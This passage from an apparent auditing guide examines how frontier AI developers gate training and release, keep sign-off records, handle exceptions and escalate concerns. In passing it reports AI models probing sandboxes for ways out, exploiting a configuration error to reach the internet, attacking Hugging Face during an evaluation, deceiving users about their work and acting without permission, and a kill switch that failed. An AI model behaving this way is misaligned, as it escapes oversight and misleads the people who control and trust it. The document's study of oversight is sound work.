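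Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less about who decides. Google DeepMind no longer names the councils involved, and none of the three described an executive risk officer in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Many frameworks include a promise to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this as a shared feature. But somebody has to give the order to halt, and at these three companies an auditor would have to look for that person's name in the internal procedures.

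### Why a gate at public release is too late

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely). In an internal evaluation, the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways out. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that month were also in an evaluation, so a gate at public release could not have stopped them.

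Ordinary internal use of a model brings other risks. OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Few customers could give a model such access to its developer's systems. Staff might also misuse a model before its release, or someone might steal it. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assurance has largely ignored the risks of internal use.

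Earlier gates also make it easier for reviewers to object. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has paid for the training and may have promised customers a date, so a reviewer who raises a serious problem is asking colleagues to throw away months of work. Raising the same problem before a training run might delay them by a week.

Whether a framework covers internal use can depend on how it defines "deployment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Under this definition, a company deploys a model as soon as its engineers use it to write production code. A company that counts only release to customers as deployment could run the same model internally for months without reaching its deployment gate. The auditor should therefore check the definition before judging whether the company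 skipped the gate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a partial answer. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. A model at the higher Critical level must also have them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. However, the company can't apply this development requirement until somebody has measured the model's capabilities. If staff test a model only at the end of training, they may discover that it needed Critical-level safeguards several weeks earlier.

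Companies can also change how often they test their models. Anthropic once had a rule to repeat its evaluations every three months, and in 2024 it reported finishing one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. This may well have improved the tests, but it also doubled the time a model could become more dangerous before anyone had to test it again.

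### Gates on training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes a gate on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and acknowledges that each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

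*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, is the most detailed press account of the guidelines. The safety case should cover the training that makes a model behave as intended, the sandboxes that contain it, and the live monitoring of what it does. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report before senior leaders review the case. The table compares this proposal with OpenAI's existing gate on deployment.

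| Part of the gate | Deployment, under the *Preparedness Framework* | Reinforcement learning, under the 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches High capability; at Critical, development needs safeguards too | A team wants to start or continue a frontier training run |
| Conditions | Safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk | The safety case covers training, containment and monitoring |
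| Evidence | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | The safety case, the dissent report and the team's response |
| Decider | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| Power to refuse | Leadership can reject the group's advice | Each reviewer can veto the run |
| Default | No deployment until the condition holds | No run without the documents; a run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |

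The proposed gate is stronger than the existing one in two ways. Reviewers see a dissent report with the argument against the run as well as the team's argument for it, and a single unconvinced reviewer can stop the run. But the reviewers may not all be independent. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains that a head or vice-president of research would be accountable for the safety case, partly through performance reviews, and people with those titles are also among the reviewers. A research leader accountable for the case would be unlikely to veto the run, so the gate would depend on the head of safety and the chief scientist.

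The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like more people to have a veto, including the board and ordinary technical staff, so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management. This would make it harder for a few executives to decide among themselves to take a risk. But it could make each person less careful, if they assume somebody else has read the whole safety case.

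The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They also leave out pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time of publication, so an auditor that week could have assessed the design of this gate but would have had almost no record of how it operated.

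Two months later, OpenAI published a much broader proposal, under which developers throughout the industry would have to show sufficient safeguards before their models passed agreed capability limits. The first limit would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its models do. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal has a trigger and a condition, but it isn't yet a gate because OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

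### What the pauses of 2026 reveal about defaults

OpenAI built some of its gates in a hurry. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, then restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

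Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met. That describes a gate, which lifts when a condition is met, rather than a delay, which ends on a date chosen in advance. To tell whether a two-week pause was a gate or a delay, an auditor would compare the date the last safeguard passed its tests with the date training restarted.

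On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

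Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and has said that it decided to do so independently of any safety incidents. Because Anthropic can pause for any reason, the delay alone doesn't show whether one of its rules required it. An auditor would ask what prompted the delay and what had to be true before pretraining could begin.

Over these months OpenAI also made stopping the default when nobody makes a decision. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This works only if staff do so even when they are tired and the alert comes in the middle of the night.

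The September guidelines replace this expectation with an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. That removes one weakness but may introduce another, because someone can acknowledge an alert in seconds and then fail to investigate it. Ideally, software would stop the run if nobody responds, and anyone who does respond would have a deadline to resolve the issue.

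By November OpenAI had built a system called Control Room into the software that runs its research models. The software needs authorization from Control Room before a model produces output. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. If someone orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software blocks every request until the service recovers. OpenAI first applied this to frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

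This is a strong default as described, but an auditor should ask for a demonstration. David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, has cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The auditor could have staff disconnect Control Room during a harmless task and time how long the model keeps running. Control Room can't stop a model that runs without requesting its permission, so the auditor should also examine the checks that OpenAI says it continually makes for models running outside the system.

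### Four hard cases

Suppose a company releases a model to twenty selected customers, then to two thousand, and then to everyone. The first release is already a deployment, because outsiders can use the model. OpenAI argues that what it learns from deployment can improve its tests and safeguards before access expands. This is a good argument for releasing in stages, provided somebody reviews what the company has learned before each expansion. If managers approve the whole timetable on the first day, every later stage goes ahead unless someone objects.

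Small updates to an approved model are harder to gate, because a company that fully reviewed every minor fix would soon stop making them. The usual solution is to exempt changes below a certain size, but a change's size is a poor guide to its danger. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a modest revision of GPT-6 Astra, but it was more deceptive in OpenAI's tests. A trigger based on capability could miss such a model, because an update could make a model less honest without making it more capable. Anthropic, for instance, promises a sabotage report for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A better rule would require a short set of behavioural tests for every update and a full review whenever the results get worse.

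In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Control Room can stop a model on OpenAI's own computers in 35 seconds, but no such system could stop a copy on someone else's. Whoever approves the release can't correct the decision later. The conditions for release therefore have to hold against people who will remove the safeguards and retrain the model, including with methods that nobody has invented yet. A company that uses the same gate for hosted and open-weight releases should require stronger evidence for open weights, and should never treat approval to sell access to a model through its own service as approval to publish the weights.

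Finally, a gate may have all six parts but never have stopped a release. Smaller interventions, such as sending a safety case back for more tests or approving a model only for certain customers, can help show whether reviewers have real power to refuse. If the auditor finds no such interventions, the company could run a drill in which reviewers receive a safety case that makes a seriously flawed argument about an invented model. Reviewers who know about the drill will read more carefully than usual, so it would be better to tell only their superiors.

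### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that the unreleased Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which it had previously required only during training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security requirements to all work on Astra, and many workloads stayed paused because they didn't yet meet them.

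OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that finding. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and other customers were to follow within days, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

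Outsiders can reasonably infer that the finding of 7 August changed how OpenAI handled the model, because the company linked specific new restrictions to that finding. They can't tell what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether Leadership followed its advice. They also can't tell whether the limits on cyber requests reduced the risk "sufficiently", because OpenAI has not said how much would be sufficient. OpenAI might also have already planned a staged release for commercial reasons, in which case the gate changed less than it appears to have. To check this, the auditor would need to compare the release plan from 6 August with what happened.

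At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain said the model had got worse in two areas. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

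If this account is right, a concern from the people testing a model reached somebody who could cancel the launch, and that person cancelled it. This is better evidence of a working gate than any published framework provides. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Companies often cancel disappointing products, and an assistant that lies about its work is both dangerous and a bad product, so we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that its customers liked.

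OpenAI probably also gave up less by cancelling the release than it seemed. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so the company already had a new flagship to sell. It also hopes to train future models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it may not lose much of the original work. Cancelling the release doesn't mean that staff stopped using the model internally. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI had set a limit for deception before it saw the results, who proposed the cancellation, and whether anybody senior argued for releasing the model anyway.

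### What an auditor should ask about each part

An auditor can ask any developer the questions below about a gate on training, internal use or release. The answers are most useful when they concern one real model, because staff asked about a procedure in general tend to describe the one they are supposed to follow.

| Part of the gate | Questions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Do training runs, first internal use, each wider release and each update all bring a model to the gate? Who decides that a change is too small to count? Is anyone using a model that never went through it? |
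| Conditions | Did the company write them down before it saw the test results? Could two careful reviewers disagree about whether they hold? Can a rival's release loosen them? |
| Evidence | What did the decider receive, and how long before the decision? How much time did the testers have? Did somebody argue the case against, and who chose that person? |
| Decider | Who decided, by name? Did that person help to build the safety case or promise the launch date? Who could overrule the decision, and what did the board learn before the launch? |
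| Power to refuse | When did the decider last stop, delay or restrict a model? Could an engineer have launched it without approval? |
| Default | What happens if a reviewer is away, nobody answers an alert or the stopping system fails? When did the company last test this, and what went wrong? |

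## Sign-off records and exceptions

People who approved a model's release can usually give a reasonable account of their decision, but months later they may misremember it or leave out the awkward parts. An auditor can check their account against the sign-off trail, which is the dated record of who approved a decision, on what evidence and over what objections. If the trail is good, an outsider can work out from it what the approvers knew when they agreed.

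### What a complete release record contains

Suppose a company in San Francisco released a model at 9:00 on Tuesday 10 March, after its head of safety had approved it. A complete record of this invented release would have eight parts:

| Part | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Model version | Weights with the fingerprint 7f3a, version 12 of the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) and version 4 of the biology filter |
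| Evaluation results | Reports on a biology test that ended on 2 March and a hacking test that ended on 5 March, plus a red-team report from 9 March, all on this version |
| Safeguards assumed | The biology filter is on for every customer, and staff monitor accounts for hacking |
| Recommendation | At 9:30 on 9 March the safety team recommends release, with two conditions |
| Dissent | A tester objects that the hacking test was too short, and the head of safety answers her in writing |
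| Decision | The head of safety approves the release at 10:40 on 9 March |
| Conditions | The filter must block 99% of the red team's attacks before launch, and testers must repeat the hacking test, with more time, by 9 April |
| Proof that the conditions held | The filter's results from the evening of 9 March, and later the report on the repeated hacking test |

A sign-off record needs to list the exact model version because a company can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. It also needs to list the safeguards because the approval covers the model only with those safeguards in place. If a salesperson gets the biology filter turned off for a large customer, that customer is using a configuration the head of safety never approved, even though the weights are the same.

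Releasing a model over an objection isn't necessarily a breach, since the objector may be wrong. The auditor should check that someone with the authority to answer the objection did so and gave reasons, rather than just writing "noted". If a year of records contains no dissent, the auditor should ask staff why, because they may not feel safe putting an objection in writing.

Conditions are easy to neglect because the team has often moved on to the next model by the time they fall due. Each one needs an owner and a date, and the proof that it was met needs some scrutiny. For red-team findings, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditor verify that a fix addresses the root cause and not just the prompts the testers used. If the testers got dangerous instructions by asking for a scene from a play, engineers might train the model to refuse such scenes, but it might still give the same instructions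 when asked for a poem.

A company should also keep the whole record of a release for at least as long as anybody uses the model. Gomez and colleagues give an example of an audit finding in which a company deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. A company could lose the evidence for a release in the same way.

### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can find models released without approval by starting with the models in use and looking for the approval of each one. Starting with the company's folder of approvals would miss any model that was never approved, because the folder has no record of it.

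The auditor therefore needs a full list of models from sources that the release team doesn't control. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains how to make one in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Auditors first get an inventory of every model the company developed or modified during the period, using its model registries (databases of saved models) and experiment-tracking systems. They then compare this inventory with the logs of training jobs and with the software pipelines that put models into service. The list should include fine-tuned models, which the company made by training existing models further. If the pipelines put 14 models into service but the registry contains only 12, the auditor can start by investigating the two unregistered models.

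The auditor also works in the opposite direction, starting with an approval and following what the company did with it. For example, the head of safety may have approved a release to 200 named customers, while account records show 2,000 people using the model a week later. The auditor can also find conditions of approval that the company didn't meet. In the invented release, an auditor who arrives in June may find no report on the repeated hacking test, which was due on 9 April. Tracing the model back to its approval might not have revealed this, because the approval existed and was sound when it was given.

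Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar trace for training data. The auditor takes a worrying output, follows it back through the records of where the data came from, and checks whether the company's filters should have removed the source. This matters for a release if, for example, the approvers assumed that the model was never trained on detailed papers about dangerous pathogens.

### Whether the company tested the model it released

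The fingerprint in the release record is a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and 7f3a stands for the first four. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The comparison takes three steps:

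1. Find the hash of the weights that the testers loaded, in the logs of the evaluation.
2. Watch an engineer calculate the hash of the weights on the servers that customers use.
3. Compare both with the hash in the approval.

The second step should be a live calculation because a number in a spreadsheet might have been copied from the approval. A large model is stored in many files, so the company needs either a hash for each file or one hash for a list of all the files. The weights never have to leave the company's servers.

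Suppose the hash on the servers begins with c91e instead of 7f3a. The company may have compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, which is a common way to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the hash even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. But the hash would also change if engineers had trained the model for another week on new data. To find out which happened, the auditor can check the change logs, where Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for unauthorised or undocumented changes to the training code and settings. If the engineers only compressed the model, the auditor should still ask whether anybody repeated the safety tests on the compressed version.

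A released model can have the same weights as the tested one but a new system prompt, a weaker filter or internet access, any of which could make it more dangerous. The company should record the version of each of these parts and compare the tested and released versions, as with the weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends that auditors verify that a company signs its weights and validates them before deployment. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key vouched for a file. If only the head of safety's office holds that key, the deployment software can refuse any model that lacks that office's signature, so a mismatch stops the launch instead of being discovered in a later audit. The auditor could test this by asking an engineer to deploy a harmless unsigned model.

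### Whether the evidence came first

For each release, the auditor puts five events in order by time: the test ended, the testers finished their report, the approver received it, she approved the release, and the model went live. If she approved the release before the testers finished their report, she can't have relied on it.

In the invented release, the head of safety gave her approval at 10:40 San Francisco time on 9 March. The document system records times in UTC, as many systems do, and shows that the testers uploaded the final red-team report at 15:10 that day. San Francisco was seven hours behind UTC, so they uploaded it at 8:10 her time, two and a half hours before she approved the release. An auditor who missed the time difference would think she had acted four and a half hours too early, and accusing her of a breach on that basis would make the rest of the audit much harder.

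Dates that people type into a document are weak evidence because anyone can type an earlier one. Timestamps that an email server or deployment system records automatically are stronger evidence, especially if the people who made the decision can't edit them.

An approval that precedes the evidence may have an innocent explanation. The approver may have read a nearly final draft. In that case, the auditor should compare the draft with the final version and look for results that got worse. Or the approver may have approved the release in advance, on condition that the model scored below 20% on a hacking test. This is acceptable if she chose the figure before anybody knew the score and somebody checked the score before launch.

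### What the approver received

A report can be saved to the company's server on time without reaching the approver. The auditor should ask for the message the approver received, with its slides and attachments, and compare it with the full reports. The auditor can start by finding the worst result in the unredacted red-team report and checking whether it appears in the slides.

Suppose the red team got the invented model to plan an attack on a hospital's network in 3 of 200 attempts. The testers described this on page 41 of their report, but the slides gave only the average success rate across all types of attack. The head of safety could have read every slide without learning about the hospital result.

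If she received the full report, the next question is whether she read it. Access logs can show when she opened the file, but not whether she read a printed copy or discussed the results with the testers. Asking her what the worst result was and why she considered it acceptable is usually more informative. She had two and a half hours to read the final red-team report and consider the safety team's recommendation. That may have been enough if she had followed the testing all week, but not if she was seeing the results for the first time.

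### How many releases to examine

These tests take time, so auditors often apply them to a random sample. Suppose a company makes thousands of small updates a year, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them skipped approval. If exactly 5% skipped it, a randomly chosen update has a 95% chance of being in order, and the chance that *n* updates are all in order is about 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs *n* to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5% or less. For a sample with no deviations, the formula is:

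n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result of ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4, so the auditor examines 59 updates. Lowering the tolerable rate to 1% raises the number to 299.

The formula no longer applies if one of the 59 updates lacks approval. An auditor who wanted to allow for one deviation would have had to plan to test 93 updates. Finding out why the update went through without approval may be more useful, since the same cause could have affected others.

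If the company made 3,000 updates, it could have released nearly 150 of them without approval even when the sample is clean. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad record. An auditor who recognises only four in five would need to examine 74 updates to reach the same confidence.

Major releases are too few for this kind of sampling. If a company made 12 releases in a year and two had defective approvals, an auditor who examined four at random would miss both defects 42% of the time (210 of the 495 possible samples). The table gives the chances for other sample sizes and for a year with only one defect.

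| Releases examined, out of 12 | Chance of missing both of two defects | Chance of missing a single defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 67% |
| 6 | 23% | 50% |
| 9 | 5% | 25% |
| 11 | 0% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

A tolerable rate of 5% makes little sense here anyway, because one defective release in 12 is already more than 8%. The auditor should examine all 12. Sampling suits the small updates better, provided the auditor chooses the sample and adds any updates that look especially risky, such as those in the last few days before a launch.

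### Exceptions

Gomez and colleagues also suggest comparing a company's release decisions with its own numerical limits on risk. If the limit on a hacking test is 20% and the company released a model that scored 23%, either somebody broke the rule or somebody with the authority to grant an exception did so.

A company can have good reasons for an exception. For example, engineers may need to fix a security flaw in a released model overnight, when the biology testers are asleep. Before it acts, the company should record the rule being waived, the reason, the model version, any extra safeguards, an end date and the name of the person who approved the exception. If the exception is only written down afterwards, it is still a breach. For real emergencies, the company can let a duty officer approve a narrow class of fixes and have the head of safety review each one the next morning.

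Whoever grants an exception should have at least as much authority over safety as the person who approves ordinary releases, and should not be responsible for the launch date. Otherwise, a team that expects the head of safety to refuse could ask a product vice-president for an exception instead. The board should regularly receive a list of exceptions so that it learns about them even when they cause no harm.

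Exceptions should also expire automatically. Suppose the company lets 40 engineers use a new model internally for 14 days before its biology test is ready. Their access should stop on the fifteenth day unless somebody renews the exception. If managers renew it six times, the engineers will have used the model for 14 weeks without the test, and the company will in practice have abandoned the rule requiring it.

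The auditor can look for such patterns by counting the exceptions to each rule and the exceptions each team requested. Many exceptions to one rule may mean the rule is badly written or nobody takes it seriously. If there are no exceptions, either everyone followed the rules or staff broke them without asking for an exception. The traces from models back to their approvals should help show which.

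### Rules rewritten just before a decision

A company can avoid the need for an exception by changing the rule. If a model scores 23% on a hacking test with a 20% limit, and the company raises the limit to 25% the week before release, the release record will show full compliance. An exception would at least have kept the 20% limit for the next model and recorded who waived it for this one.

Companies also change rules for good reasons, and often notice that a rule is flawed only when they first have to apply it. Suspicious timing is therefore a reason to investigate, but not a finding. The most useful test is to apply the old rule to the decision. If the model would have passed anyway, the change made no difference to that release. If it would have failed, the auditor should find out:

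- who proposed the change, and whether they had already seen the model's results
- whether anybody without a stake in the launch agreed to it
- whether the company announced and explained the change before the release

The dates of internal drafts matter more than the date of publication, because a company may have worked on a new rule for six months and published it the week of a launch by coincidence.

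Anthropic finished one round of evaluations late, then lengthened the interval between rounds. Because it disclosed the delay, outsiders could see both the breach and the change that followed. The order of events matters because if Anthropic had extended the interval a week before the deadline, there would have been no breach to disclose.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* is harder to interpret. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI wanted to focus on the "specific risks that matter most" and explicitly excluded abuses around persuasion. Less than a month later, security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI said the framework covers severe harms and applies to deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks are not already addressed by a safeguards report. It also pointed to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety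 testing for models more powerful than any others in the industry.

The older statement is some evidence that OpenAI didn't invent this approach for GPT-4.1, but it doesn't explain the exclusion of persuasion. To tell whether the company changed its rules with this model in mind, an auditor would need to know when somebody first proposed the exclusion, when OpenAI decided to release GPT-4.1, and whether it already had results on how persuasive the model was.

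### The Deployment Safety Board

Three press accounts of missing approvals at OpenAI concern its early safety reviews, for which it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", and used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

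Microsoft appears to have given GPT-4 to users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, which found that Microsoft bypassed the board and quietly tested the model through Bing in 2022. Windows Central gives a similar account, based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had earlier described public evidence of a test, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had pointed out. Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but this is less certain because the other two accounts don't confirm it.

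Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, since the review may have come after the Indian test but before the public launch in March 2023. An auditor who started with the board's approvals would have found one for GPT-4 and might have concluded that the approval process had worked. An auditor who started with a list of the models running in Bing would have found that people in India were using GPT-4 before anyone had approved it. OpenAI's auditor would probably have needed Microsoft's records to get that list. Whether the test was a breach also depends on whether the two companies counted a limited test on real users as a first release.

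*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. According to this account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

We can't tell from this account whether Altman misled the directors or was mistaken himself. Either way, a release record with a separate entry for each enhancement would have let them check in a few minutes and made them less dependent on the chief executive. Natasha McCauley, another former director, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

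*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony from the same trial by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, probably the one shared with Microsoft. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", so the exception may never have existed.

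Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Murati's testimony, as Harrison Dupré reports it, concerns a false claim about the lawyers and doesn't establish that the company released the model without a review.

David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer, and he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts. Still, his principle seems right, because directors who object to a missing review only when the model does harm will find out too late that their release gate doesn't work.

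Two later findings favoured OpenAI, but neither shows whether the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the directors' decision to fire Altman in November 2023 and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", according to Fortune (2024). Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, though Musk said he planned to appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.

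An auditor could try to settle the matter by asking OpenAI for the lawyers' written clearance, if they gave one, and the board's dated decision on the model. If OpenAI could produce neither, the auditor would report having no evidence that the model had passed its gate, regardless of what Altman and Murati had said to each other.

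## Escalation pathways

The objections in a release record come mostly from people who took part in the decision, but the person who first notices a safety problem may not be one of them. For example, an engineer might find that the company's monitoring software misses a third of its AI agents. She needs an escalation pathway to someone with the authority to act, which at a frontier developer usually means stopping a training run, restricting a model or delaying a launch.

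The engineer is escalating a concern if she tells a manager that the software ignores a third of the agents and asks for a fix before the next training run. If she tells a colleague over lunch that the company is moving too fast, she is disagreeing with its strategy, and nobody has to respond with a decision. Staff at AI companies argue about safety every day, and most of these arguments don't need an escalation pathway.

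An incident report describes something that has already happened. The engineer would file one if an agent that the software ignored had broken into another company's server. Taking her concern to a regulator or a journalist, perhaps because nobody inside the company had acted on it, would be external whistleblowing.

Escalations can be hard to tell from disagreements, and a manager who wants to avoid a concern has a reason to call it a difference of opinion. A sensible rule is to treat a concern as an escalation if the person raising it says it is one. This will let in some weak concerns, but somebody can close those quickly with a written reason.

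### From the first message to the reply

Suppose the engineer discovers the gap in monitoring at 4:00 on a Monday afternoon. A complete pathway would take her concern through six steps:

1. She raises it through any reasonable channel, such as a form, a hotline or a message to her manager.
2. Whoever receives it logs it the same day, with the time of her first message, and sends her a copy of the entry.
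3. Someone outside the monitoring team does the triage, which means judging how serious and urgent the concern is.
4. That person sets a deadline. It might be one hour if the ignored agents are running with internet access, or ten days if they are all switched off.
5. Someone with the power to stop the agents decides what to do, and records the reasons.
6. The engineer gets a reply that explains the decision and tells her how to appeal.

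She also needs a route around her manager in case the concern is about him. If he had told the team to leave those agents unmonitored, reporting the gap to him would achieve little and might put her job at risk. That route should lead to someone he doesn't manage, and a concern about the chief executive should go to the board.

Like a release gate, the deadline needs a default outcome. If the deadline passes without a decision, the concern should go automatically to the next level of management. Otherwise, a busy manager can effectively reject a concern by not responding to it.

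The person who decides may reasonably conclude that the company can accept the risk. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives described a possible example in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

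If this third-hand account is right, the concern reached people with enough authority, and they answered it. But they don't seem to have given a good reason, since a launch date doesn't make an unmonitored test safer. An auditor would look for a log entry and ask who accepted the risk, whether they had any estimate of it, and whether the two employees could have appealed to the board. The members of Congress also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

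### The channels that companies publish

Companies usually describe their channels for raising concerns in a sentence or two. Microsoft's framework lets employees report concerns about it through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they wish, with a promise of protection from retaliation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers employees to the company's published *Raising Concerns Policy* and commits OpenAI to tracking and investigating reports that it has broken the framework.

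Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches, and a report about that officer's own conduct would go to one or more members of the board. The officer would also regularly tell the board about substantial cases and overall trends. Staff could therefore report a possible breach without going through a manager, but the process might not cover a danger that the framework missed.

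None of these promises includes a deadline for a decision. An auditor should therefore ask for the internal procedure behind each channel. If the procedure has no deadlines either, the auditor can report this as a design weakness without examining any actual concerns.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has made parts of the pathway compulsory since 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused in the report.

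The law also forbids frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a covered employee for certain disclosures, or using a contract or policy to prevent such disclosures. The employee may make these disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee authorized to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

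A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer on the monitoring team probably qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that a customer has had the biology filter turned off probably doesn't. The definition doesn't mention contractors, who do much of the industry's red-team work. California's general whistleblower law may still protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

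The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the state's frontier AI law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Many serious concerns would fall short of that. But the law also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee can report a broken promise even when much less is at stake. Vague promises also make it harder for staff to show that they had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken one.

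An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that keeps poor records of why it fires people may struggle to meet this demanding standard.

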